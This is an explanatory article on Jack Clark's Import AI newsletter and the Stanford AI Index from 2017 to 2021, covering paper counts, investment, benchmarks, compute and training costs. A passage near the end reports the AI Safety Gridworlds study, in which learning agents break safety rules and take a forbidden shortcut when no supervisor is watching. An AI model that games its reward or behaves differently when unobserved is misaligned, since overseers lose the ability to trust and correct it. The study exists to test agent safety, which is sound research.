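# Jack Clark's Import AI newsletter and the Stanford AI Index, 2017 to 2021

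## The newsletter, the Index and Clark's part in both

Import AI is a weekly email newsletter that Jack Clark started in 2016. In it, he summarises new research on artificial intelligence (AI) and some policy news, and says why each item matters. The AI Index ("the Index") is a Stanford University project that has published data reports on AI since 2017, on subjects ranging from the number of research papers to the accuracy of image-recognition systems. A steering committee of academics and industry figures directs the Index. Clark sat on the committee from the start and was co-directing the project by the 2021 edition.

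Clark came to the newsletter and the Index from journalism. He studied English literature and creative writing at the University of East Anglia, then covered computing for The Register, a technology news site, and for Bloomberg. In 2016 he moved to OpenAI, the AI laboratory that later built ChatGPT, where he worked on strategy and communications and rose to policy director. He left in 2020 and co-founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. So while the first three Index reports came out, Clark was both working in the AI industry and helping decide what the Index measured about it.

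The only sources for the size of the newsletter's readership are biographical notes. The U.S. House of Representatives (2018) posted one in April 2018 that gives the readership as more than ten thousand experts. *Jack Clark*, a 2022 event page of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), gives it as more than 25,000 people. Both figures presumably came from Clark, and there is no sign of how anyone counted the experts.

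### How an issue of Import AI is built

Clark kept closely to a weekly schedule. Issue 71 came out in December 2017, during the week of NIPS, the big machine learning conference. Issue 178 came out on 23 December 2019, 107 issues and about 107 weeks later.

A single issue covers many topics. In *Import AI 129*, Clark wrote about a collection of 18 million labelled images, an Uber system that generates its own training exercises, and video of people making hand signals at a drone. A survey of what 2,000 Americans think about AI appeared near the end. Matthew van der Merwe, a guest contributor, wrote the policy items in that period, and Clark edited them.

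An item from two issues earlier follows the usual format. Clark announces a new challenge in image captioning in the headline, and in a teaser line below it he asks whether the reader thought computers had already beaten people at this. He then summarizes the work of researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology and Facebook, who had made nocaps, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems) for describing photographs of objects that the standard training captions rarely or never mention. He explains how the test works, how the researchers got usable captions from paid crowd workers, and how well the systems did. One of them scored 72.3 on familiar objects, against 83.3 for people, and 41.4 on unfamiliar ones, against 91.4 for people. Under the heading "Why this matters", Clark argues that better benchmarks speed up research by exposing what current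 methods cannot do. The item ends with links to the paper and the project's website.

In the issues of late 2017, that paragraph of judgement has no fixed place or name. A year later nearly every research item has one, and Clark does most of his arguing there. He can be harsh. In *Import AI 178*, Clark (2019) discussed a paper whose authors reported 93.4% accuracy at telling deceptive walkers from honest ones by their gait. They had recruited 88 people on a university campus to walk naturally and deceptively. Clark called the accuracy figure "an illusion" because the data could not support it, but credited the authors with adding a longer discussion of limitations after he publicised the paper on Twitter.

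Some issues also carry news about OpenAI, then Clark's employer, under a separate heading that names the company. Every issue ends with a short science fiction story and a note on what inspired it. The story in *Import AI* 71 is about a man who has quarrelled with his household AI and must bargain with it to get at the chicken wings in his fridge.

### The founding of the Index

The idea for the Index came from Yoav Shoham, an emeritus professor of computer science at Stanford. He argued that people discussing AI were "flying blind", without the data they needed to judge credibly what was going on, and that the field needed a "fact-based measuring stick" (Stanford News, 30 November 2017). Shoham recruited three others to the first steering committee: Raymond Perrault of SRI International, a research institute in California; Erik Brynjolfsson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT);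 and Clark of OpenAI. The four then hired Calvin LeGassick as project manager.

The Index grew out of an older Stanford project, the One Hundred Year Study on AI, or AI100. Eric Horvitz, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, and his wife, Mary Horvitz, had started AI100 three years earlier and endowed it to review the field over the long term. Its first report, in 2016, tried to predict how AI would affect a city in 2030. Russ Altman, the Stanford bioengineer who directed AI100, wanted a more continuous set of metrics to accompany these occasional reviews, and AI100 provided seed money for the Index.

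The launch article, *Stanford-led artificial intelligence index tracks emerging field*, compares the Index to gross domestic product and the S&P 500 share index, which makes it sound somewhat more unified than it was. GDP and the S&P 500 each add up amounts of money to produce one number, whereas the first Index followed at least 18 separate series, including course enrolments, job openings and media mentions, with no common unit. The founders did not collect most of the data themselves. It came from the publisher Elsevier, the job sites Indeed and Monster, the company database Crunchbase and others, so the Index's coverage depended a good deal on what other organisations had already counted for their own purposes. Google, Microsoft and the Chinese news app Toutiao joined AI100 in funding the work.

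Stanford HAI's *The 2017 AI Index Report* (2017) sorted its measures into three groups. (HAI is Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, which later became the Index's host.) Volume of activity covers "how much" is happening in the field, such as conference attendance or venture capital going into start-ups. Technical performance covers "how good" AI is, such as how well computers understand images or prove mathematical theorems. Derivative measures relate one trend to another, and include the AI Vibrancy Index, an exploratory composite of academic and industry trends. The report also listed areas where machines had come close to human performance or passed it, discussed why such comparisons are difficult, and included comments from AI experts.

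### Four editions, 2017 to 2021

The first edition looked mostly at the United States, as Shoham said at the launch. The second, published in December 2018, had two stated aims, to correct that and to update the first year's figures. Future Skills Centre's *Artificial intelligence index* (2018) reproduces text that attributes the North American slant of 2017 to a shortage of partners abroad rather than to any "intrinsic bias". That explanation is believable, given how much of the data came from outside suppliers, but the slant would still have misled a reader comparing countries.

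The committee more than doubled for 2018. *The AI Index 2018 Annual Report* (Shoham, Perrault and colleagues, 2018) lists nine members, with Shoham as chair. John Etchemendy and Juan Carlos Niebles of Stanford had joined, along with Barbara Grosz of Harvard, James Manyika of the McKinsey Global Institute and Terah Lyons of the Partnership on AI. Zoe Bauer managed the project, and Stanford's Human-Centered AI Initiative, the forerunner of the institute, published the report, which ran to 94 pages according to Tech Brew's *AI Research Growing Rapidly, According to 2019 AI Index Report* (2019).

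The third edition appeared on 11 December 2019, according to Klein's *2019 AI Report Tracks Profound Growth* (2019). The same nine people sat on the committee, with Perrault now coordinating the report and Saurabh Mishra as project manager and editor-in-chief. In *The AI Index 2019 Annual Report*, Perrault, Shoham and colleagues (2019) tracked three times as many data sets as the year before and filled some 180 pages before the technical appendix. They also added two online tools, one for comparing countries on 34 indicators and one for searching the text of recent papers. In October 2019 they had brought together more than 150 experts for a workshop on measurement in AI policy. The report no longer followed the 2017 scheme. Technical performance was now one chapter of nine, and volume of activity was spread over several others, on research, conferences, the economy and education.

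Stanford has no edition dated 2020, so the 2021 report is the fourth. Its editors again expanded the data and worked with a wider range of outside organisations to calibrate it. Clark announced the report, which lists him as co-director, in issue 240 of the newsletter. Stanford and Clark have also used "co-chair", as does *Jack Clark*, a biography from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The two titles seem to refer to the same job. The OECD's event page calls him "policy director" of the Index, which may be a mix-up with his old title at OpenAI.

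The 2021 report lists Clark's affiliation as the OECD and the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), an international body that advises on AI policy. He co-chaired an OECD working group on how to classify and define AI systems and was an expert member of GPAI. But the listing leaves out Anthropic and OpenAI, which he had left the year before. The 2018 and 2019 reports had put OpenAI next to his name.

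### How Clark publicised the reports

Clark was thinking about how to measure AI progress a week before he announced the Index. In issue 70 of the newsletter, he invited readers to a meetup at the 2017 NIPS conference and offered four sample questions for three-minute talks. One was how to develop a thesis about progress in AI and then measure it. This was a passing remark, and the other questions were about robotics, biased data and the meaning of AI safety.

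Clark made the announcement in issue 71, under a heading that described the Index as "a project I'm helping out on". He listed the kinds of data the Index covers but gave no figures from the report. He also linked to the website and pointed to a photograph of himself and Shoham presenting the report to Chinese academics and officials in Beijing. Most of the item is a request for help. He wanted future editions to cover far more countries, include better statistics on diversity and try to measure bias, and he asked readers with ideas to write or to find him at the conference. He also said that trying to measure things had "forced me to rethink various things", but did not specify what they were.

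A year later, issues 124 to 129 of Import AI, from December 2018 and January 2019, carried no item on the Index's second report. VentureBeat's *AI Index 2018 machine learning report is required reading* (2018) urged subscribers to its newsletter to read the full report, partly because of the organisations behind it, and named OpenAI, Clark's employer, first among them.

The 2019 edition got the top of issue 178, twelve days after publication. Clark disclosed that he sat on the committee and had "spent a bunch of this year working on this report". He picked out four numbers:

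- 300% growth in peer-reviewed AI papers
- 800% growth since 2012 in attendance at NeurIPS, the new name of NIPS
- $70 billion of investment in 2019
- 40 academics leaving for industry in 2018, up from 15 in 2012

The newsletter gave no dates for the first figure, growth of 300%. Perrault and colleagues had measured it from 1998 to 2018, and that much growth over twenty years is much less startling than a reader of the newsletter might have supposed. All four figures count activity, so Clark asked Sam Bowman, a language researcher at New York University, how well the systems worked. Bowman told him that researchers were solving hard tests about as fast as they could invent them, and that nobody had yet solved language understanding "in any satisfying way".

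Clark went further in an interview two weeks later with the trade site Datamation, published on 7 January (Maguire 2020, *The Artificial Intelligence Index*). He was surprised by how close the data showed the United States and China had become as research nations. He said he had been travelling to Washington every five or six weeks for two years and kept hearing there that the Chinese could only steal ideas. The Index gave him data to answer that claim. It supports him on quantity, since China had passed the United States in the number of papers in 2006. On quality, he allowed that Chinese papers were "a bit less" good, which is generous, since Perrault and colleagues put the citation impact of American papers, adjusted for field, about 50% above that of Chinese ones.

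Clark also discussed the 2019 report's finding that the computing power used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. He called this "bloody strange" and thought the implications huge. The interview omits that the estimate came from his employer, OpenAI, which had published the trend in 2018, as his newsletter reported in issue 127. This does not make the estimate wrong, but its appearance in the report was not independent confirmation.

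Maguire also asked about jobs. Clark expected the effect of AI on the workforce to be "extremely messy", and admitted to an "almost naive belief" that governments would cope better if they had good data. The Index had little data on employment, because the figures would have to come from detailed censuses of individual industries, which the United States was only starting to carry out. "Right now we're kind of blind," he said. Shoham had made the same complaint two years and three reports earlier.

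## Measuring how much is going on in AI

The Index's measures of activity, such as paper counts and investment totals, do not show how well AI systems perform. The number of papers published in a year can double whether or not the technology improves. Progress can also come without much growth in activity. In Stanford HAI's *The AI Index 2021 Report* (2021), the number of AI conference papers for 2019 is only 9% higher than for 2010. Yet in those years deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, transformed what computers could do with images and language.

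The counts can still show where people and money are going, as long as the reader knows what each one takes in.

### Papers

The 2017 edition put the yearly number of AI papers at more than nine times its 1996 level. The next year, despite further growth, Shoham and colleagues put it at eight times. They had changed the definition of an AI paper. The first edition counted only AI papers that Scopus, Elsevier's database of academic publications, also filed under computer science. The second counted any paper with "artificial intelligence" in its title, abstract or keywords, whatever its quality. The number of computer science papers grew sixfold over the same period, so a good part of the rise in AI papers was due to the general growth of computing research.

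Shoham and colleagues compared regions using a separate count by Elsevier. Elsevier used software to extract about 20,000 terms from AI textbooks, course syllabuses, patents and news articles, and people then cut the list to 797. Some of these terms also matched papers outside AI, such as biology papers about neural networks. Elsevier therefore trained a classifier on 1,500 hand-picked AI papers to remove the false matches, which left about 600,000 papers. The yearly figures were about twice those in the 2017 edition and about half those in a report from Tsinghua University in Beijing, which used another database, so the highest of the three counts was about four times the lowest.

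Estimates of growth also vary. Perrault and colleagues found 300% growth, a quadrupling, over twenty years, while Stanford HAI reported nearly twelvefold growth from 2000 to 2019. Both figures come from Scopus, but they cover different sets of publications.

Preprints, which researchers post online before peer review, grew faster still. The number of AI preprints on arXiv, the main repository, went from 5,478 in 2015 to 34,736 in 2020. Some of that growth comes from researchers who once sent their work only to a journal and now post it on arXiv as well.

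### Start-ups, students and job adverts

The 2017 edition reported that the United States had 14 times as many active AI start-ups as in 2000, and that yearly venture capital investment in them was six times as high. For the next edition, Shoham and colleagues checked a random sample of 109 companies. Only 68 developed AI systems, and the other 41 (38%) probably just used them. Companies also drop out of the count when they go public, are bought or shut down, so a very successful company can lower the count just as a bankrupt one does. Venture funding for American AI start-ups grew 4.5-fold from 2013 to 2017, but funding for all start-ups doubled, so AI's share of the total slightly more than doubled.

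Enrolment in introductory machine learning courses at a few leading American universities was five times as high in 2017 as in 2012. Nearly every university told the Index that its recent numbers depended on how many places it could offer. The University of Illinois attributed its growth to bigger classrooms and extra sections. Enrolment therefore understates demand, and it doesn't measure what the students learned.

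Conference attendance is similarly limited by venue size, because organisers book venues more than a year ahead. The pandemic removed this limit in 2020, when most conferences went online and total attendance at nine of them almost doubled. One robotics conference let people watch its sessions for up to three months, which sharply increased its attendance figure. The chart shows in-person and online attendance as a single line, although watching one recorded talk at home is hardly comparable to travelling to a conference for a week.

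The largest multiples come from job adverts. American openings that asked for deep learning skills rose 35-fold between 2015 and 2017, though from a very small base, and an advert that listed several AI skills was counted once under each. Shoham and colleagues also tracked installations of industrial robots, which had grown by 500% in China since 2012. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, objected in the same report that most such robots have little or no AI in them, and suggested counting Roomba vacuum cleaners instead.

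### The AI Vibrancy Index

The 2017 edition combined three of these series into one number, the AI Vibrancy Index, meant to show how lively the field was. The series were AI papers in Scopus, enrolment in introductory AI and machine learning courses, and venture investment in AI start-ups. Because the series had different units, the Index divided each by its value in a base year, then took the unweighted average of the three resulting multiples. The 2017 edition used 2000 as the base year and took its enrolment figures from Stanford alone. The second edition moved the base year to 2010 and added enrolment at other American universities.

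Both the base year and the weights affect the result, as these invented figures show:

| Invented series | 2000 | 2010 | 2017 | 2017 as a multiple of 2000 | 2017 as a multiple of 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 10,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 | 4 | 2 |
| Students | 400 | 500 | 2,000 | 5 | 4 |
| Investment | $4 billion | $1 billion | $12 billion | 3 | 12 |
| Average | | | | 4 | 6 |

Here the field is four times as lively as in 2000 but six times as lively as in 2010, even though there were more papers and more students in 2010 than in 2000. This happens because investment was high at the end of the dot-com boom and low ten years later, so growth measured from 2010 starts from a low base. If investment gets half the weight and the other two series a quarter each, the figure since 2010 rises from 6 to 7.5, while the figure since 2000 falls from 4 to 3.75.

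Equal weights do not give the series equal influence either. In the last column, investment supplies 12 of the 18 points that go into the average. Shoham and colleagues noted that venture investment also largely drove their actual index, because it had grown the most, and they invited readers to download the data and choose other weights. With equal weights, the index mostly reflected American investors' enthusiasm rather than scientific vitality.

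### From one number to a comparison of countries

In 2019 the name passed to a different kind of measure, the Global AI Vibrancy Tool. This online tool compared 28 countries on 34 indicators, according to Stanford HAI's *2019 AI Index Report* (2019), and let users set the weights. Shoham told VentureBeat (2019) that adding up numbers to rank countries distorts the picture, and that a ranking was "way premature". But Tech Brew reported that Tortoise Intelligence had just given the United States a score nearly double China's and called the country the "undisputed leader".

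Shoham had a good case against giving each country a single score. Perrault and colleagues found Finland strong in AI education, India in the spread of AI skills, Singapore in government support and Israel in private investment per head. A single score would hide all four findings. It would also force a choice between totals, which favour big countries, and figures per head, which favour small ones. And a country with many papers and little investment could score the same as one with few papers and a lot of investment, so the score wouldn't help a government decide whether to fund universities or companies.

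The Index eventually published a ranking. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024), a paper from Stanford HAI, describes a version that covers 36 countries, using 42 indicators and weights set by a panel of experts. Stanford HAI announced that the United States came first. Expert weights are easier to defend than equal ones, but they are still judgements. The 2021 version had only 22 indicators, so a country's position in one year is a poor guide to whether it has moved since.

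### The United States, China and Europe

The first edition's data on start-ups, venture capital and students covered only the United States. Shoham and colleagues reported that 83% of the AI papers Scopus listed for 2017 came from outside the country, which showed how much a US-only view left out, at least in research. They added enrolment figures from universities in countries including China, Mexico and Israel, and patents and robot installations by region. But the start-up and investment series still covered only the United States, and the 2018 Vibrancy Index still relied on American data for students and investment.

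Even with worldwide data, the order of the three big research powers depends on what one counts:

| Share of world total | United States | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI papers in Scopus, 2017 | 17% | 25% | 28% |
| AI journal papers, 2020 | 12.3% | 18.0% | 8.6% |
| Citations of AI conference papers, 2020 | 40.1% | 11.8% | 10.9% |

The first row is from Shoham and colleagues, and the other two are from the 2021 edition. Europe means 44 countries in the first row and the European Union in the others, which explains some of Europe's fall from first place to third. A paper with authors at Harvard and Oxford counts once for the United States and once for Europe. An author who lists an affiliation as "Google" counts as American, while one who lists "Google Zurich" counts as European.

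Citations, a rough sign of how much other researchers use a paper, favour the United States in most of the data. In 2016 American AI authors received 83% more citations than the world average, and European authors received about the average. But Stanford HAI found that in 2020 China narrowly passed the United States in its share of journal citations, with 20.7% to 19.8%. Conferences matter more than journals in much of AI, so the American lead in conferences probably counts for more. The 2021 AI Index is inconsistent about the number of conference papers. According to its list of main findings, the United States consistently published more than China over the decade, but according to its first chapter, China overtook the United States in 2019.

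Patent data are worse. Shoham and colleagues attributed about 30% of AI patents in 2014 to the United States and 16% each to South Korea and Japan. They stopped at 2014 because patents take so long to appear. The Tsinghua report ranked China first, but Shoham and colleagues could not work out its definitions. By 2021 the editors had a larger database, but only 8% of its records for 2020 named a country or region, so they left the national shares out of the main report. That was the right decision. The missing data also cast some doubt on the 2019 edition's finding that North America accounted for over 60% of AI patent citations, because that finding seems to rest on the same database.

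The 2021 edition also compared hiring and investment. For hiring, LinkedIn counted the members with AI skills or AI jobs who had started with a new employer, divided that by its total members in the country, and scaled the result so that the average month of 2016 equaled 1. Brazil ranked first of 14 countries, with an index above 3.5, followed by India, Canada, Singapore and South Africa. The index measures growth since 2016, so a country that already hired many AI specialists that year is less likely to rank high. LinkedIn also covers less than 40% of the workforce in China and India.

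AI job adverts in the United States fell from 325,724 in 2019 to 300,999 in 2020. The report gives the drop as 8.2%, but it is 7.6%; the higher figure comes from dividing by the 2020 total instead of the 2019 total. The editors suggested that the pandemic or a more mature job market caused the drop.

Private investment in AI start-ups exceeded $40 billion worldwide in 2020, up 9.3%, though the number of newly funded companies fell for the third year running. American companies received $23.6 billion, Chinese companies $9.9 billion and British companies $1.9 billion. These figures exclude public money, which is substantial in China.

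A broader total that included mergers, share offerings and minority stakes rose 40% to $67.9 billion in 2020. That implies about $48.5 billion for 2019, well below the $70 billion that Clark quoted from the 2019 edition, which appears to have used the same categories. Mergers made up most of the 2020 total, including Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment. Such deals change who owns a company and may not fund any new research.

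### Activity and computing power

If activity tracked progress, we would expect it to respond to the resources put into AI. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) tested this over about five decades in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* and found that the yearly numbers of AI papers and patents double roughly every ten years, while the stock of computing power doubles about every two years.

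Douglas and Verstyuk explain the gap with a standard formula from economics, Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α), where Y is research output, K is computing power, L is the number of researchers and A is a measure of productivity. The exponent α sets how strongly output responds to computing power. They took its value from American research and development firms rather than fitting it to the data. Wages make up about 80% of the value those firms produce, which leaves 0.2 for α. Computing power doubles five times in ten years, so it grows 32-fold. Because 32^0.2 = 2, that growth would double the number of papers if the number of researchers stayed the same. More researchers would make output grow faster, so the formula matches the real figures less closely than this calculation suggests.

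The ten-year doubling time depends on what is counted. The 2019 edition's growth of 300% in twenty years matches it, but the 2021 edition's twelvefold growth implies a doubling about every five years, and arXiv preprints doubled in under two years. Douglas and Verstyuk also found that patents grew much faster after 2012. Their figure for computing power covers all private investment in computers in the United States and assumes that AI's share of it stays constant, which they themselves doubt. Nvidia, whose chips run much of modern AI, had revenue equal to 3% of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 and 18% in 2022.

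Still, the comparison is a good reason not to infer one kind of growth from another. The combined benchmark scores that Douglas and Verstyuk assembled double every two and a half to three years, far faster than the number of papers over the long run and somewhat slower than computing power. Predictions of AI progress based on the long-run paper count would have been too low, and those based on computing power alone somewhat too high.

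Activity counts can also miss a slump. Douglas and Verstyuk say that the "AI winters", periods between the 1970s and the 1990s when research stalled and funding shrank, do not stand out in their analysis. They had only one data point per decade before 2000, so a winter would have had to be very long to show up.

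## Measuring how well AI systems perform

The Index used benchmarks to measure whether AI systems were improving. The best known in these years was ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million labelled photographs. In its main test, a system assigns each photograph to one of 1,000 categories. Top-1 accuracy is the share of photographs for which the system's first choice is correct, while top-5 accuracy also counts those for which the correct category is among its five best guesses.

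A human baseline is the score people get on the same test. ImageNet's baseline came from one Stanford graduate student, who practised on 500 images, labelled 1,500 more and got 5.1% wrong by the top-5 rule. The AI Index (2021) called this "a very rough baseline", and a second student might have scored quite differently. Other baselines came from crowd workers, whom researchers paid to answer a sample of the questions. So a claim that a system beats humans may mean that it outscored one student, or the average of crowd workers who answered quickly for little pay.

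A benchmark is saturated when the top systems score so high that their scores no longer show which is better. This can happen well below 100%, because some questions have no single right answer. People score well under 100% on Visual Question Answering, a test of open-ended questions about pictures, because they disagree, paraphrase and misspell.

A high score on a test also does not show that a system will do well outside it. A system that labels photographs almost perfectly may be unable to do anything else, and it may do badly on photographs unlike those in the test.

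### From photographs to reading tests

The 2017 edition tracked tasks including image recognition, parsing, translation and question answering. The error rate for image recognition on ImageNet fell from 28% in 2010 to less than 3% in 2016. Parsing, or working out the grammatical structure of a sentence, improved more slowly. Shoham and colleagues found a gain of only nine percentage points between 2003 and 2018.

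For translation, the Index used BLEU, a score for how closely a machine's wording matches a human translation. English-to-German scores were 3.5 times as high in 2018 as in 2008, though that doesn't mean the translations were 3.5 times as good. The organisers also changed the test sentences every year, which probably contributed to a drop in scores in 2017.

The first edition's list of human-level milestones ran from Othello, checkers and chess to Go and classifying skin cancer. Shoham and colleagues added four in 2018: a capture-the-flag video game, the video game Dota 2, grading prostate cancer and translating Chinese news. They warned that these results did not show whether a system could generalise to other tasks. The Dota 2 entry is weak even as a claim about a single game, since the system, built by Clark's employer OpenAI, had beaten amateurs but lost to professionals.

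ImageNet's annual competition ended in 2017, which left the Index without new scores on a hidden set of test images. From 2018 it took scores from published papers, whose authors had tested their systems on a public set of images. Researchers can adjust a system until it does well on images they can see, so the later scores are a little easier to achieve. Some later systems also trained on extra photographs from social media, which helped top-1 accuracy reach 90.2% in January 2021, compared with about 60% in December 2012.

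In 2018 the Index added two language tests. GLUE averages a system's scores on nine tasks, such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. The AI2 Reasoning Challenge, or ARC, consists of 7,787 multiple-choice science questions from school exams. Its harder Challenge Set contains 2,590 questions that two simple programs both got wrong. One program was based on searching text, and the other on which words occur together. Most questions have four options, so the first score of 27% on the Challenge Set was barely better than guessing.

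Systems passed GLUE's baseline for non-expert humans in June 2019, 13 months after its release. Its makers had by then released a harder successor, SuperGLUE. The Stanford Question Answering Dataset, or SQuAD, had a similar history. Systems answer questions about Wikipedia articles and are scored on how much their answers overlap with the correct ones. SQuAD 2.0 adds more than 50,000 questions whose answers are not in the article, so a system must also recognise when to give no answer.

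The scores below come from Shoham and colleagues, the 2021 edition of the AI Index report, and the technical chapter of the third edition, *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019*.

| Benchmark | Early score | Later score | Human baseline passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | 67.75 (August 2016) | 95.38 (2020) | September 2018 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 66.3 (May 2018) | 93.01 (2020) | March 2019 |
| SuperGLUE | 88.9 (October 2019) | 90.3 (early 2021) | By early 2021 |
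| ARC Challenge Set | 27 (April 2018) | 67.7 (September 2019) | No baseline given |

Systems took 25 months to outperform people on the first version of the SQuAD test and ten months on the second. Progress probably did accelerate somewhat, but researchers also started the second test with systems already built for most of it, because two thirds of its questions came from the first.

Progress was sometimes slower than people expected. In 2019 the Index asked users of Metaculus, a forecasting site, whether a single model would average at least 90% on SuperGLUE by May 2020. The median forecast was a 90% chance. Google's T5 model was then about one point short, but no system reached that score until around the start of 2021.

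### Training time and computing power

Shoham and colleagues also measured how long it takes to train a system to label ImageNet photographs accurately. The time fell from about an hour in June 2017 to about four minutes in November 2018. The 2019 edition tracked training on rented cloud computers, where the time fell from about three hours in October 2017 to 88 seconds in July 2019, a period of 21 months that the editors described as a year and a half. Those two figures are not quite comparable, because the 88-second result came from a different competition, which set a target for top-1 accuracy instead of top-5.

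Training time is useful to a developer who wants to try many ideas in a day, but it is a poor measure of efficiency because a laboratory can shorten a run by using more chips. The best time fell again, from 6.2 minutes in December 2018 to 47 seconds in July 2020, while the amount of hardware used rose sharply.

The 2019 edition's other new measure was OpenAI's estimate that the computing power used in the largest AI training runs was doubling every 3.4 months. The AI Index credited the company and pointed readers to its blog for the method. When OpenAI's analysts knew enough about a system's design, they counted the arithmetic operations in its training. Otherwise, they multiplied the number of chips by the training time and usually assumed the chips ran at a third of their capacity.

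The Index put the total increase at 300,000-fold, which is about 18 doublings. At 3.4 months per doubling, that takes a little over five years, so the growth ended by early 2018 at the latest. If it had continued to the end of 2019, the increase would have been a factor of tens of millions.

Computing power also fits awkwardly under technical performance, because it is an input, like money or staff, and a company could double it without improving the result.

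### What it cost to train an ImageNet model

Cost is a better guide to efficiency than time, because a laboratory that uses more chips has to pay for them. When Clark announced the 2021 AI Index in *Import AI 240*, he used cost as his example of "breakneck rates of improvement". He wrote that the cost of training an ImageNet model on a public cloud had fallen from about $2,000 in 2017 to $7.43 in 2020.

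Clark's end figure matches the 2021 edition of the AI Index, but his starting figure of $2,000 does not. The 2021 edition gave about $1,100 for October 2017 and a fall of around 150 times, while Clark's numbers imply a fall of about 270 times. His $2,000 probably came from the 2019 edition, which gave $2,323 for the same month. Both editions took their data from DAWNBench, a Stanford project that collected training results from many teams, but they seem to use different entries.

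The $7.43 was the price of training a model to 93% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, a target that the newsletter item omits and that readers can't infer from the phrase "ImageNet model." This fixed target was fairly modest, since it was below the graduate student's 94.9% and well below the almost 99% reached by the best systems of 2020. Training the best system of that year cost far more.

The number of halvings is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the starting cost to the final cost, and the halving time is the number of months elapsed divided by the number of halvings. Between 27 and 38 months elapsed from October 2017 to some point in 2020.

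| Starting cost | Fall | Number of halvings | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,100 (2021 edition) | 148-fold | 7.2 | 3.7 to 5.3 months |
| $2,000 (Clark) | 269-fold | 8.1 | 3.3 to 4.7 months |
| $2,323 (2019 edition) | 313-fold | 8.3 | 3.3 to 4.6 months |

Clark's error hardly affects the halving time, because nearly doubling the starting cost adds less than one halving. A more serious problem is that the cost did not fall steadily. By September 2018 it had fallen to slightly over $12, halving about every seven weeks even from the lower starting cost of $1,100. The fall from there to $7.43 took at least another 16 months, which implies a halving time of about two years or more.

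Almost all of the improvement came in the first year. The 2019 edition's starting entry had taken more than 13 days to train, and teams may not have tried hard to save money before DAWNBench began ranking them on cost. The 2021 editors credited better algorithms and cheaper cloud computing, and both surely helped. But a forecast of the 2021 cost based on the average rate of decline would have been about a dollar or less.

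### How Import AI argued over measures

In the newsletter, Clark treated new tests as newsworthy in themselves. In issue 124 (December 2018), he welcomed a metric for synthetic video and argued that a field progresses faster once its researchers share a test.

Synthetic video needs a special metric because a generated clip has no correct answer to compare it with. Researchers had already addressed this problem for images with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which uses an image-recognition network to turn real and generated images into lists of numbers, then calculates how far apart the two groups are. A lower distance suggests more realistic images. Google researchers applied the same idea to video and illustrated it with generated sequences from the game StarCraft, according to Commercial Integrator's *Google Proposes New AI Video, Audio Metrics* (2019).

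Clark's theory is plausible. When every team reports its score on the same test, a good idea from one of them is easy to spot and copy. Devi Parikh, who helped run the Visual Question Answering challenge, told the Index in 2019 that there had been "no silver bullet" behind the progress on it, only steady work by several research communities. That year 41 teams entered, and the best accuracy rose by 2.85 points to 75.28%. This fits the theory but can't prove it, since a popular problem attracts both researchers and tests.

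A shared metric can also mislead a whole field if it rewards the wrong thing. The Fréchet distance depends on the features one network extracts from an image, which may differ from what people notice. The 2021 editors suggested that human judges might become more important as generated images improved, though judges are slower and cost more than an automated metric.

In issue 128, Clark discussed the gap between scores and real use and asked whether benchmarks are reliable. Researchers from Purdue University and elsewhere had gathered five million images from 140 public cameras over 24 hours and run YOLO, a widely used object-detection program, on them. At night, YOLO missed cars lit only by streetlights and sometimes mistook the streetlights for headlights. Its count of the cars parked on a street also varied over time. The researchers estimated that labelling every image would take about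 600 days, so they checked YOLO's answers on 13,440 of them. Clark concluded that people would need trustworthy data of this kind before they were confident enough to adopt AI, and that the algorithms had to improve.

Issue 71, which announced the Index, also covers *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of small simulated worlds for testing whether AI agents behave safely. There are nine worlds, each laid out like a chessboard (Leike, Krakovna and Orseau, 2017, *Specifying AI safety problems in simple environments*). The agents learn by trial and error from a reward, a number that goes up when they do what the designers have chosen to encourage. Each world also has a performance score, hidden from the agent, that reflects what the designers actually want.

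Suppose a rule forbids a shortcut, and a supervisor takes away reward whenever the agent uses the shortcut. If the supervisor is absent, the agent can use it and keep its full reward, but its hidden score still falls. The agent would pass a test that recorded only the reward.

The researchers tried two standard learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow. Both earned substantial rewards by breaking the safety rules, and Rainbow was only slightly safer than A2C. Clark defended scoring agents on something they cannot see, though it may seem unfair. He argued that the world is full of situations in which nobody spells out the safe thing to do, and that the designers wanted to reproduce this. The designers admitted that their test worlds were very simple, so passing would not show that an agent was safe anywhere else. Failing was more informative, because an agent that breaks a rule in a simple world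 is unlikely to follow it in a more complicated one.

### Narrow scores and general intelligence

Many researchers objected that scores like these do not show intelligence. The 2019 editors themselves warned that a language model may do well on GLUE by picking up on statistical patterns in the questions. An average score can also hide large differences between tasks. Microsoft's DeBERTa model averaged 90.3 on SuperGLUE against 89.8 for people, but that does not mean it beat them on every task.

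Brenden Lake of New York University told the Index that no single number or task could capture human-like learning. His Omniglot test measures whether machines can learn new handwritten characters from very few examples. It has five tasks, including recognising a character and inventing new ones. In three years, researchers had made notable progress on recognition but less on the other four tasks.

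These objections are right about what a score proves, but a score can still be useful. A hospital that wants software to grade prostate cancer has little need for general intelligence, but it does need to know that Google's system graded 70% of samples correctly, compared with 61% for pathologists, and whether those samples resemble the hospital's own.

The Index had no measure of general AI. Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, said this was because nobody knew how to measure it. Leaving it out was better than inventing a number, but it meant that readers could see rapid progress on dozens of tasks without learning whether machines were becoming more broadly capable.

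Measuring breadth mattered more after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, because the model could attempt many tasks after seeing a few examples or none. Average accuracy across 42 benchmarks rose with model size. An average like this comes closer to measuring breadth, although someone still has to choose the tasks and their weights. The AI Index's 2021 editors expected new tests for such models and said that some of the models' abilities would be hard even to define.

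The set of available tests is also biased. The 2019 editors pointed out that many measures of progress exist because developers can already build systems that partly solve the task. Areas where AI is making no progress may have no measure to plot. A report full of rising lines can therefore be too optimistic even if every line is accurate.

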